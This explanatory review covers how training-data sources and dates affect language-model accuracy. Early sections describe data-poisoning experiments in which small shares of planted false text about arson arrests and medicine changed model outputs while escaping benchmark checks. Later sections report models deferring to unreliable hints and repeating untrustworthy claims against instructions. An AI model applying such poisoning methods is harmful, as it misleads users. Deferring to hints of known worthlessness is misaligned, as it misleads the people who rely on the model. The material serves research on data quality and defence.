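The researchers put 100 passages from the posts into a training run of 256,000 tokens, and they made up 1.76% of the total. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model asserted that police had arrested people for arson. It did so in 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the false number, 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other 8.

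A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that combined the correct figure of 24 with the phrase "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers. Passages with the false figure but accurate wording about charges led to no such claims. This matters for judging sources, because an article whose numbers are all correct can still teach a model a false account of events.

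Training on false statements changed scores on general knowledge tests little more than training on true statements did. One model's MMLU score fell by 4.39 points after it was trained on false statements about capitals, but this score was only 0.31 points lower than after the matching training on true statements. A developer who looked only at MMLU could easily miss the false capitals.

### Very small amounts of medical misinformation

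The earlier medical study by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, similarly found that standard benchmarks didn't identify models trained on medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work, the team simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used training corpus, by adding AI-written medical misinformation. The risk of harmful output was significantly greater even when misinformation made up as little as 0.001% of the training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers to prompts meant to provoke them.

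False text's share of the writing on its subject matters more than its share of the whole corpus. If genuine text about a vaccine made up 0.01% of a corpus, and false text about it made up 0.001%, there would be a tenth as much false text as genuine text. The same amount of false text spread over every subject would affect a model much less.

Lower weights for unreviewed medical pages would reduce exposure to such an attack, since the attacker in this scenario hides false articles in the invisible code of ordinary websites. The team's own defence works after training, by comparing a model's output with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but about one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless.

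These experiments show that false text can change what a model says and does, even when it is a small part of the training data. They don't measure how much weighting sources would help, because weighting changes the text's average accuracy by a few points and also changes its subjects and style. Experiments on the mix of sources measure the combined effect of these changes.

### Removing one source at a time

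The most systematic early experiments come from Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to test the effects of a corpus's age, filters and sources. For the tests of sources, they divided the Pile into nine groups, left out one group at a time, and trained each model further to answer questions. They then compared the models on 27 sets of questions. These are some of the changes relative to a model trained on the full corpus:

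| Source removed | Share of text removed | Average change | Biomedical questions | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −4.6 | −5.9 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 7% | −1.4 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −1.2 | −5.8 | −1.5 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Other academic papers | 13% | +0.2 | −0.9 | +2.2 |
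| Social media and forums | 1% | +0.4 | +0.1 | +3.5 |

Removing PubMed hurt biomedical answers most, which supports including reviewed text on subjects where accuracy matters. But removing Common Crawl hurt them nearly as much, and it hurt answers to academic questions far more than removing the academic papers did. Longpre and colleagues suggest that varied web text and books already cover many academic subjects. They recommend collecting more of both and leaving out as few sources as possible.

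The results in the table are hard to interpret, partly because the groups differ in size. Common Crawl was the largest group, so removing it also removed the most text. Wikipedia was so small that removing it might have little effect even if each article was very valuable. Random variation could also account for many of the smaller differences, since removing the social media group, only 1% of the text, raised the score on academic questions by 3.5 and lowered the score on questions about web text by 3.7.

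The same team tested a text-quality classifier on C4, the older web corpus, using Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as examples of good text. Two of the filtered versions each kept 73% of the corpus. The model trained on the version without the lowest-rated text scored 1.2 higher than the model trained on the full corpus, and the one trained without the highest-rated text scored 3.1 lower. But all the filters that removed low-rated text hurt performance on questions about books.

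Many questions in both sets of tests include a passage that contains the answer. Like DCLM's benchmarks, these tests don't measure whether a model would choose the true year over a popular false one.

Later experiments, such as Li and colleagues' test of adding favoured sources to DCLM, have usually measured prediction or benchmark scores as well. *BioMamba* (2024) compares continued training on PubMed alone with continued training on a mixture of 80% PubMed, 10% web text and 10% Wikipedia. For a model with 370 million parameters, training on PubMed alone raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 69% on Wikipedia-style text. Even on unseen PubMed text, perplexity was 9.91 after training on PubMed alone and 9.32 after training on the mixture. The small amount of general text apparently helped the model keep abilities it also needed for predicting medical text. These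 scores don't measure whether the model's medical claims were true.

### More Wikipedia and invented names

The clearest test of whether an edited source stops a model from inventing things, in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022), gave a discouraging result. Models continued short factual prompts, and any name of a person, place or other thing in the output counted as an error if it didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. This measure is harsh, because the article may omit a correct name, but it agreed fairly well with an expert's judgements.

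A model with 1.3 billion parameters got names wrong 52.4% of the time, and 52.5% of the time after further training on Wikipedia alone. The original training text already included Wikipedia, so this is close to a test of giving a reviewed source more weight, and the extra weight did not lower the error rate.

Lee and colleagues blame the errors on how training software cuts articles into pieces. A piece of the article about Barack Obama may include the fact that "he" served as a senator from Illinois but not his name. The model can then attach the fact to the wrong person. When the researchers put the article's title in front of every sentence, the error rate fell to 34.4%. Adding titles resembles MeCo's use of web addresses, but a title identifies the text's subject rather than its source.

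They also ignored the loss on the first half of each sentence, on the theory that what makes a sentence true or false usually comes late. This simple case of token-level weighting, with a coefficient of 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, lowered the rate further, to 31.6%.

Adding titles let a small model nearly match the 33.3% error rate of a model about 400 times larger, which had 530 billion parameters and no extra training. The large model was still well ahead on a stricter measure, with Wikipedia directly supporting 11.8% of its continuations, compared with 4.2% of the small model's. Adding titles seems to have helped the small model stay on the subject, which reduces one kind of fabrication, without giving it the larger model's knowledge.

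### Human-written and model-written facts

Developers can also use reviewed text in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares human-written text from Wikipedia with text that a model wrote itself. The researchers fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters to write biographies, summarise plots and define medical terms. They split the models' new answers into separate claims and counted how many of them were supported by Wikipedia.

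Some of the model-written training text went through a filter first. One filter kept claims that Wikipedia supported. Another used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether a claim is true. The researchers interpret its output as what the model believes. They kept the number of claims the same in each training set. These were the results for Mistral-7B:

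| Text used for fine-tuning | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Human-written | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Human-written, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Model-written, random choice of claims | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Model-written, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Model-written, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

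The model's own text worked best when the probe had filtered it, even though it contained more false claims than the human-written text. Much of the advantage came from the filtering. Without it, human-written text did better in three of the nine combinations of model and subject, including two of the three for medical terms.

A probable explanation is that text full of unfamiliar facts teaches a model to state things it hasn't learned, while familiar text teaches it to stay within what it learned earlier. On plots, training on human-written text even reduced the accuracy of another model, Llama 2, from 47.4% to 25.8%.

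The gains also came with much shorter answers, which contained far fewer false claims but also fewer correct ones. Before fine-tuning, Mistral produced about 63 claims per biography, roughly 19 of them correct. After the most successful fine-tuning, it produced about 10 or 11, 8 of them correct, and declined to answer 29% of the time.

These results don't transfer directly to source weighting in pretraining, when a model has to learn unfamiliar facts. But they suggest that a developer who saves reviewed text for the end of training may get less from it than one who uses it early, especially if much of it covers facts that appear in only a few documents.

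### Review status on its own

None of these experiments varied review status while holding topic, style and length fixed, and a brief search found no other study that did. So it seems nobody has directly measured whether checking the training text makes a model more accurate.

The nearest real example is *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), which describes a medical model whose developers repeated some papers more than others. They asked doctors to score types of publication, journals, citation counts, dates and subject labels between 0 and 1 for quality and usefulness in practice. They added up the scores for each paper, added 1, and randomly rounded the result up or down to a whole number of copies. A paper whose scores totalled 1.4 would get two or three copies. This weights sources by expert judgement, but it combines journal prestige with the type and age of the study, so any improvement in the model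 could be due to any of them.

A cleaner experiment would separate the effect of selecting documents from the effect of correcting them, since reviewers reject some papers and make authors correct the ones they accept. To test correction, a developer could train one model on early drafts of papers and another on the published versions, then ask both about claims that changed between the two. To test selection, the developer could train one model on accepted papers and another on rejected papers matched for topic, length and style. Some conferences, including ICLR, publish rejected submissions that could be used for this.

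A test of whether the choice of sources makes a model more accurate would have to focus on claims that editorial review changed or excluded. A benchmark such as MMLU contains few of these, so two models could get the same score even if one had learned many more retracted findings.

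## Which sources trained models draw on and believe

Developers would have less reason to weight training documents by source if models already learned to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. A model that had learned to rely more on encyclopaedias than on forums might give the correct year for a treaty even after training on 40 pages with the wrong year and only 5 with the right one. Researchers look for this ability by tracing a model's answers back to its training documents and by showing trained models conflicting claims from named sources.

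### Influence functions

Training-data attribution means estimating which training documents caused a given output. A developer could remove one document, train the model again and see how the output changed, but doing this for every document would take millions of training runs. Researchers therefore use an influence function, a formula that estimates how the output would change if one document had slightly more weight in training.

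Suppose a developer gives document z a small extra weight ε, as in loss scaling. The best values for the parameters then shift by about

−ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

and the loss on an answer q changes by about −ε × I(z, q), where

I(z, q) = ∇ℓ(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

is the document's influence on the answer. Here ∇ℓ(z) and ∇ℓ(q) are gradients, which give the rate at which the loss on the document and the loss on the answer rise as each parameter increases. H is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves around its lowest point. A positive influence means that extra weight on the document would make the answer more likely.

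In a model with one parameter, these are ordinary numbers. If the gradient is −3 for the document and −2 for the answer, raising the parameter lowers both losses, so learning the document also helps with the answer. With H = 4, the influence is (−2 × −3) ÷ 4 = 1.5. With H = 40, it is 0.15, because changing the parameter raises the loss on the rest of the corpus more.

Nobody can compute exactly how much each training passage influences a large model's output. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) studied a model with 8 billion parameters, whose Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries. Its method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers and estimates the Hessian from how those numbers vary together. Even the compressed gradients for the 365 million passages in the corpus took up 87 terabytes.

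The formula also assumes that training ended at the lowest possible loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that developers usually stop earlier. Retraining isn't a perfect check either, because chance differences between two runs also change the answers, and it takes a lot of computing time even for small studies. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces how models learn grammar, checking the scores by retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours.

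### Matching the words instead

OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, uses no gradients and instead searches for stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). It keeps the longest and rarest matches, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the conversation. Because the developers sorted the corpus in advance, much like the index of a book, a search through 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

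They warn that a match is neither proof that the document caused the answer nor evidence that the answer is true. In the treaty example, a match that includes the wrong year can only come from pages that give that year, so a user would see some of the 40 false pages and none of the 5 that contradict them. The tool does give the original address for most web documents, so the user can at least see who published the claim.

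Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. In passages of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke up the matches, and the true source no longer ranked first. Paraphrased facts in a model's output would presumably cause the same problem.

### Factual answers and reasoning

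*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to compare how models answer factual questions with how they solve simple maths problems. The study ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each of 80 answers per model, for two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. When the smaller model named the world's tallest mountain, the most influential document was a quiz containing the same question. For maths problems, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 7.4% of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's.

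The maths answers depended more on documents that demonstrated a method. When the models calculated the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents usually included a formula or code for it. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others, whereas answers to different factual questions depended on mostly different documents.

The types of source also differed, with Wikipedia and trivia sites prominent for facts, and mathematical text, code, scientific preprints and Stack Exchange prominent for reasoning. Stack Exchange's share of the most influential documents was ten times its share of the corpus. It was similarly overrepresented among the documents that made the right working less likely, so influential documents don't always help. Still, the result suggests that a developer who favoured only reviewed text would lose some of the material from which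 models learn to reason.

The ranking covered only 2.5 billion tokens of a much larger corpus. The researchers acknowledge that the most important documents for a maths problem could be outside their sample, though they think this is unlikely.

### Influential documents that don't state the fact

*TRAK* (2023), an earlier attribution method, defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a given fact. Chang and colleagues tested whether these examples are the documents that state the fact. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, on 5,415 facts.

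The keyword search's top ten passages included a statement of the fact in 84.5% of cases, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar's. But when the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for the keyword search's.

Some influential passages contained a clue to the answer. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Others seem to have made the model more likely to produce a particular word in general. When the model wrongly answered that the word "Présent" was English, one of the top passages repeated the sentence "Sorry, this entry is only available in English". A few were irrelevant, such as a podcast listing that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac began.

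Timing may explain part of the mismatch. The researchers measured the gradients at the end of training, and if a model learned a fact early, further training on the passages that taught it would change the model little by then. The mismatch also shrank as models grew, so the largest current models may depend more on passages that state the fact.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter test in November 2026 by training models with and without the relevant text. From a Wikipedia corpus, they removed every sentence that named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many sentences that named only one. For each of the 261 facts that the model learned only from the full corpus, they looked at the ten most influential sentences. Only 19% of these sentences named both parts, while 66% named just one. The models were tiny by current standards, but the result agrees with the earlier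 one.

Influence scores are a poor basis for source weights, because giving extra weight to the most influential passages would favor the page that repeats "only available in English". *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), which argues for using attribution to choose training data, concedes that the examples with the most influence so far may not be the best choice for further training. These studies also don't show whether editorial review made any difference. Wikipedia could be prominent simply because it packs many facts into little space.

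### A ranking of invented sources

Another approach is to give a model two conflicting claims, name a source for each and see which it prefers. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did this in *Whose Facts Win?* with 13 open models and 7,440 pairs of claims. Each pair consisted of two tables about the same fictional person, building, event or other entity. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two.

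The sources were fictional too, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about a real entity or publisher. These sources included government offices, newspapers, ordinary people and social media accounts with names like @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers also showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour the first or last option.

The preference for a source is the change in the model's answer when the sources appear:

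SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

P(A | …) is the probability the model gives to value A. If the model gives A a probability of 0.55 without sources, and 0.70 when a government office supports A and a newspaper supports B, then SP = 0.15 in favour of the government office. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference for the value itself. The researchers average SP over all the pairs.

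When sources conflicted, the models followed a fairly stable credibility ranking, with government first, then newspapers, and then ordinary people and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. When allowed to answer "Can't be answered", most models still usually chose one of the two values, although nothing in the prompt showed which was right.

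Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. On this evidence, models show little of the credentialism that critics fear, at least when judging individuals. All 13 models did favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, although Dong and colleagues found that a website's popularity was almost unrelated to its accuracy.

The test shows that models respond to the type of source even when the style and content of the claims are the same. It can't show whether the ranking makes models more accurate, because neither of the invented values was true.

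### How repetition reverses the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether the ranking would hold when the weaker source appeared more often. They put one government table against two identical tables from social media, in three arrangements:

| Support for the social media claim | Average shift towards it (points) | Preferred source |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 33.9 | Social media |
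| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 | Government |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 | Social media |

A second account made little difference unless the table appeared again, and a second copy from the same account was almost as persuasive as one from a different account. The models responded to repeated text rather than independent support. The same weakness lets copied pages dominate an unweighted corpus, though here the copies are in the prompt.

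Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and also told it to consider the sources. When a repeated claim had no source and the government contradicted it, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The training also worked for types of source that weren't in the training data, which contained only newspapers and ordinary people. The researchers don't know whether it would work on real search results, where copies are seldom identical.

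### Real news outlets

Models' credibility judgments also seem to reflect the reputations of well-known outlets. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed screenshots of news articles to models that can read images and asked whether the source was credible. In their main experiment, they changed only the name at the top of the page. A 7-billion-parameter model assigned "Yes" a probability of about 99.8% for *The New York Times* and about 1% for the *National Enquirer*.

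The model's ranking of eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Eight outlets are too few for a precise estimate, and the model made some mistakes, such as placing the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*. The outlet's name mattered about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the evidence in the article, while the author's name did not outweigh the evidence.

Recognising a reliable outlet is useful only if the model gives that outlet's claims more credence. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this with a benchmark called Learn2Discern, using 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials. They asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model that a news site had reported some figure, and asked again. The reported figure was either the true value or a third, half, two times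 or three times that value. The model's update was the change between its two answers, so a model that moved from 90 to 120 after being told that a site had reported 200 had an update of 30.

If models took reliability into account, they would make larger updates for more reliable sites. The researchers chose 132 news sites that varied in reliability and popularity, using the combined expert scores of Lin and colleagues to measure reliability. For every model, the correlation between reliability and update size was between 0.02 and 0.06. Given the same claim from two sites, models made the larger update for the more reliable one only 51–52% of the time. Overall, update size correlated more strongly with popularity (0.07) than with reliability (0.03), though both correlations were tiny.

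Larger and newer models were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. This suggests that developers can't count on scale alone to improve how models judge sites, although the newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025.

These results seem to contradict the clear ranking in *Whose Facts Win?*, but the tests differ. A government office and an anonymous account are further apart than two news sites, and a model that sees both claims together has to choose between them. In Learn2Discern the model sees one claim at a time and could accept whatever the user reports. Telling two of the models that a web search had confirmed the attribution produced similar results.

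### Misjudging a source and failing to act on the judgement

A model can ignore reliability because it can't distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones, or because it can but doesn't use the distinction when answering. Ashkinaze and colleagues separated these failures by having models rate each site before answering again. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the expert scores, so the models misrated many sites but could partly distinguish better sites from worse ones.

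The correlation between the models' updates and their own ratings was 0.46. A model that acted fully on its ratings would have had a correlation close to 1, even if the ratings were wrong. Both failures are therefore substantial. Asking for a rating first helped a little, raising the correlation between updates and expert scores from about 0.03 to 0.09.

The failure to act is easier to see in the Synthetic Media Literacy Test. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, wrote documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to the anonymous forum 4chan. Every document carried a web address or other source label, and the instructions told models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model failed when the poor source was 4chan:

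| Model | Answering from 4chan alone | Choosing between *Britannica* and 4chan | Summarising both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

When 4chan was the only source available, the right response was "I don't know", but most models almost never gave it. Yet the same models usually chose *Britannica* when it was available, so they could tell the two sources apart. OpenAI's o3 chose wrongly in only 1.3% of direct conflicts but included 4chan's claims in 40.7% of its summaries.

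When asked, the models could also identify which sources were better. In one case, Gemini's written reasoning described fan fiction as "not a factual source", but its summary mentioned a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. Models that reason in writing before answering generally did better, perhaps because they could refer back to such judgements. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

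When the researchers used real news articles with a planted contradiction, the failure rate rose from an average of 20.3% to 28.8% for GPT-4o and from 9.3% to 24.0% for Gemini. Articles from Reuters and from unreliable news sites look much more alike than an encyclopaedia entry and a 4chan post, so the models had probably been relying partly on style.

Ahdritz and Kleiman think this weakness may come from pretraining, where models see documents in no particular order and without source labels. They suggest adding the labels to fix it, but didn't train a model to test this.

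### Scientific and spiritual testimony

A good judge of sources would also consider the subject, since a source can be reliable on one but not another. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with six models and three studies.

Guan tested language models on impressive-sounding but meaningless statements that earlier researchers had shown to people in 24 countries. People found the statements more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. The models mostly found them more credible from the spiritual leader. When Guan replaced the New Age vocabulary with words such as "entropy" and "decoherence", most models found the physicist more credible, although the new statements were just as meaningless. Each version used only two statements, but the reversal suggests that the models were judging whether the speaker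 suited the wording.

Another study had an expert call the mechanism behind a belief "a mystery". People lost confidence in both religious and scientific beliefs. Models role-playing the same people lost confidence in the scientific beliefs but hardly any in the religious ones.

The third study gave models the track records of two people in a fictional village. One had forecast the river's level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks, and the other in 10 of 20. All six models trusted the better forecaster more on new forecasts. Five also believed that person more about the natural causes of other events, such as a summer fever, but almost none did when the same person blamed spirits. Models can therefore use evidence of accuracy when they are given it, and they limit its use by subject. But a forecasting record is also little evidence that someone knows what causes a fever, so it isn't clear that models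 set these limits correctly.

### Effects of the prompt and of later training

All these tests of belief put the source in the prompt, next to the claim. They measure how a model responds to an attributed claim, which matters for chatbots that search the web, but they don't measure how much the model learned from each source during pretraining. Apart from small experiments such as those on implicit meta-learning, there is little evidence on whether a source's reliability affects what a model learns from it.

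The models had also been trained after pretraining to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which could make them more inclined to agree with anything a user mentions. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions for three small reasoning models. In other versions, the hint came from the user's friend or dog. All three hints made the suggested answer more likely. The professor's hint had the strongest effect, while the dog's had about the same effect as the friend's.

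The researchers also told two of the models how often a source was right. If a source is right with probability r on questions with four choices, and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, its hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

ln(3r ÷ (1 − r))

This is zero at r = 0.25, where the source is only guessing, and negative below that. But both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or 0%.

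Guo and colleagues suspect that reward training, in which a model earns points for preferred answers, could cause this. They had no access to the models' training history, so they trained a small network on an artificial task and rewarded it for following hints from both a useful source and a useless one. It also learned to follow the useless source, though less strongly. If ordinary chatbots have learned something similar, the weak results in Learn2Discern may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with the user, and a model that has only been pretrained might treat sources differently.

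As with labels in training, a model's preference among sources named in the prompt may not affect its answers to questions that name no sources.

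## What a document's date is worth

Even a reliable source can mislead a model if its text is old. A 2015 newspaper article that correctly named a country's prime minister may be out of date now. Most web pages have more than one date, so a developer who wants to weight documents by age has to choose which one to use.

### Publication date, crawl date and period described

A text's publication date is when someone released it, and its crawl date is when a crawler copied it. Researchers call the period a text describes its focus time. An encyclopaedia article about a treaty signed in 1920 might have a publication date of 2015 and a crawl date of 2024.

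A document's publication date shows what words such as "today" and "next week" refer to, as Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's High Time*, a survey of question answering about time. Its focus time, the period it is about, helps to show whether its age matters. A 2015 article about the 1920 treaty should still be right, but one about "the current prime minister" is probably out of date. Newer text isn't always better evidence, because a model needs text from the period to learn how people saw an event when it happened.

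A page's crawl date shows only the latest date the text could have been written, and removing duplicates makes that date even less informative. *Olmo 3* drew on 104 crawls, and 67% of its 38.7 billion documents were exact copies of others, partly because crawlers return to the same sites. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes keeping the most recent copy of each page, after which fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 remained. *RedPajama* (2024), which documents another large web corpus, also worked from the newest crawl back to the oldest. When the newest copy is kept, a page written in 2012 and still online in 2023 carries the date 2023.

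### Reported and effective cutoffs

Developers usually announce a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches what the model learned. To find it for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on every version and looked for the month where it was lowest.

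One RedPajama model trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia was best at predicting versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its corpus came from versions older than 2023. New crawls contain many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites, and deduplication misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Another corpus, RefinedWeb, excluded wikipedia.org but still included such copies.

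Models trained on the Pile did much better. Their effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. The Pile contains relatively little crawled text, and its developers had repeated the Wikipedia copy three times. Cheng and colleagues found an earlier effective cutoff in a model trained on a version without the repeats. Upsampling a copy whose date is known can therefore make a model's knowledge more current, a benefit of source weighting unrelated to the source's accuracy.

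A model could write as if it were 2024 while giving facts from several years earlier. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used models' verb tenses to infer which year they treat as the present. For 13 models that had only been pretrained, the inferred date differed from the end of the training text by an average of 10 months.

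### How prediction worsens with distance in time

In October 2026, Thomas, Block and Goldblum published *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, which measures how much the age of training text matters. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three web corpora, which together range from 2013 to 2025. They used about 8 billion tokens for each model and dated each page by the year it was crawled.

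Some years are harder to predict than others, so the researchers compared each model with one trained on the test year itself:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The excess is the loss on one year's text for a model trained on a different year, minus the loss for a model trained on the same year. If a model trained on 2015 has a loss of 3.2 on text from 2020, and a model trained on 2020 has a loss of 3.1, the excess is 0.1. In all three corpora, the excess grew smoothly as the two years moved apart, and it was larger when a model had to predict later text than earlier text. One likely reason is that a 2020 crawl still contains pages from 2015, whereas a 2015 crawl contains nothing from 2020.

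Part of the change comes from Common Crawl widening its coverage in 2017, when the number of distinct hosts doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two. The sharpest yearly change in subject matter came at the same time.

Thomas and colleagues then tested whether a developer should leave out old text. At each cutoff, they trained one set of models on all the text up to that date and another on only the last five years, and measured how well both predicted text from the following year. The five-year models were usually better on web text and on PubMed's biomedical papers. On papers from the preprint site arXiv, neither set had a clear advantage. They suggest sampling old text less often as it ages, rather than discarding it, and checking the choice on recent text from the subject that matters. Choosing between the two approaches based on the most recent year's results gave the better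 one in 97% of cases. On web text, choosing based on five-year-old results gave the better one only 51% of the time, no better than chance.

Newer data also helped in later training. For PubMed, further training on the most recent year always gave the best predictions for the next year, but for arXiv it did so in only 12 of 18 cases. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities, average accuracy was 2.63 points higher with examples from the latest year than with the same number of examples from all earlier years.

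Older studies disagree about how much recent pretraining text helps. Longpre and colleagues found that models performed worse when the pretraining text and the test data came from different periods, but *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) found no relationship between newer pretraining text and performance on social media tasks. The effect probably depends on the task. A model trained on newer text may have a lower loss on next year's web pages because it knows their topics and vocabulary rather than any new facts.

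### A weight that halves every five years

A developer could turn the advice to sample old text less often into a formula. If the weight halves every five years, a document of age a gets

w = 2^(−a/5)

If a page's weight halves every five years, a new page has a weight of 1, a five-year-old page 0.5, a ten-year-old page 0.25 and a twenty-year-old page about 0.06. Five years is only an example, since the experiments compared a sharp cutoff with no cutoff and didn't test gradual weights.

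Suppose a charity has changed its director. Sixty old pages name the previous director and 20 new pages name the current one. If the model simply follows the weighted counts, and the old pages are ten years old, the current director gets a probability of

20 ÷ (20 + 60 × 0.25) = 0.57

Without the weight, it would be 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. The same formula can be applied to the treaty from earlier sections, whose year never changes:

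| Fact | Pages | Right answer, no weight | Right answer, with weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current director | 60 outdated pages, ten years old; 20 correct new pages | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Current director | 60 outdated pages, one year old; 20 correct new pages | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Treaty year | 40 wrong and 5 right pages, all the same age | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Treaty year | 40 wrong new pages; 5 right pages, ten years old | 0.11 | 0.03 |

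The weight helps a lot with old changes but very little with recent ones, because pages from last year still count 0.87 each. A shorter half-life would help with recent changes but also cut the weight of everything else more steeply. For a permanent fact, the weight does nothing if all the pages are the same age, and it makes the model worse if the careful pages happen to be the old ones.

Giving old documents less weight can make a model less likely to learn permanent facts, even undisputed ones. If a ten-year-old page gets a quarter of the weight of a new one, four such pages about an obscure battle count only as much as one new page. This is a particular problem for long-tail knowledge, meaning facts that appear in only a few documents.

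*ANML* proposes a separate decay rate for each field, which would keep mathematics from losing weight at a rate meant for news. But a single news report can contain facts that stay true, such as the result of the 2015 election, and facts that go out of date, such as the name of the "current" minister. The formula also needs the publication date. If a developer uses the crawl date instead and keeps the latest copy of each page, an outdated page gets full weight for as long as its site stays online.

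### Putting the date before the text

A date label lets a model use a document's date without reducing the weight of old pages. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. A model trained on both "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid" and "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Juventus" may divide its confidence between the two clubs. If the first sentence follows "year: 2012" and the second "year: 2019", both can be true.

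They further trained a 737-million-parameter version of T5, an earlier Google model, on news articles from 2010 to 2018. On questions whose answers changed between 2010 and 2020, date labels raised the score from 26.6 to 28.2 out of 100. The score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. Nine separate models, one for each year of articles, scored 27.3, although together they had nine times as many parameters. *TiMoE* (2025) also trains separately by period, using a model made up of several "experts" that each learn from one slice of time.

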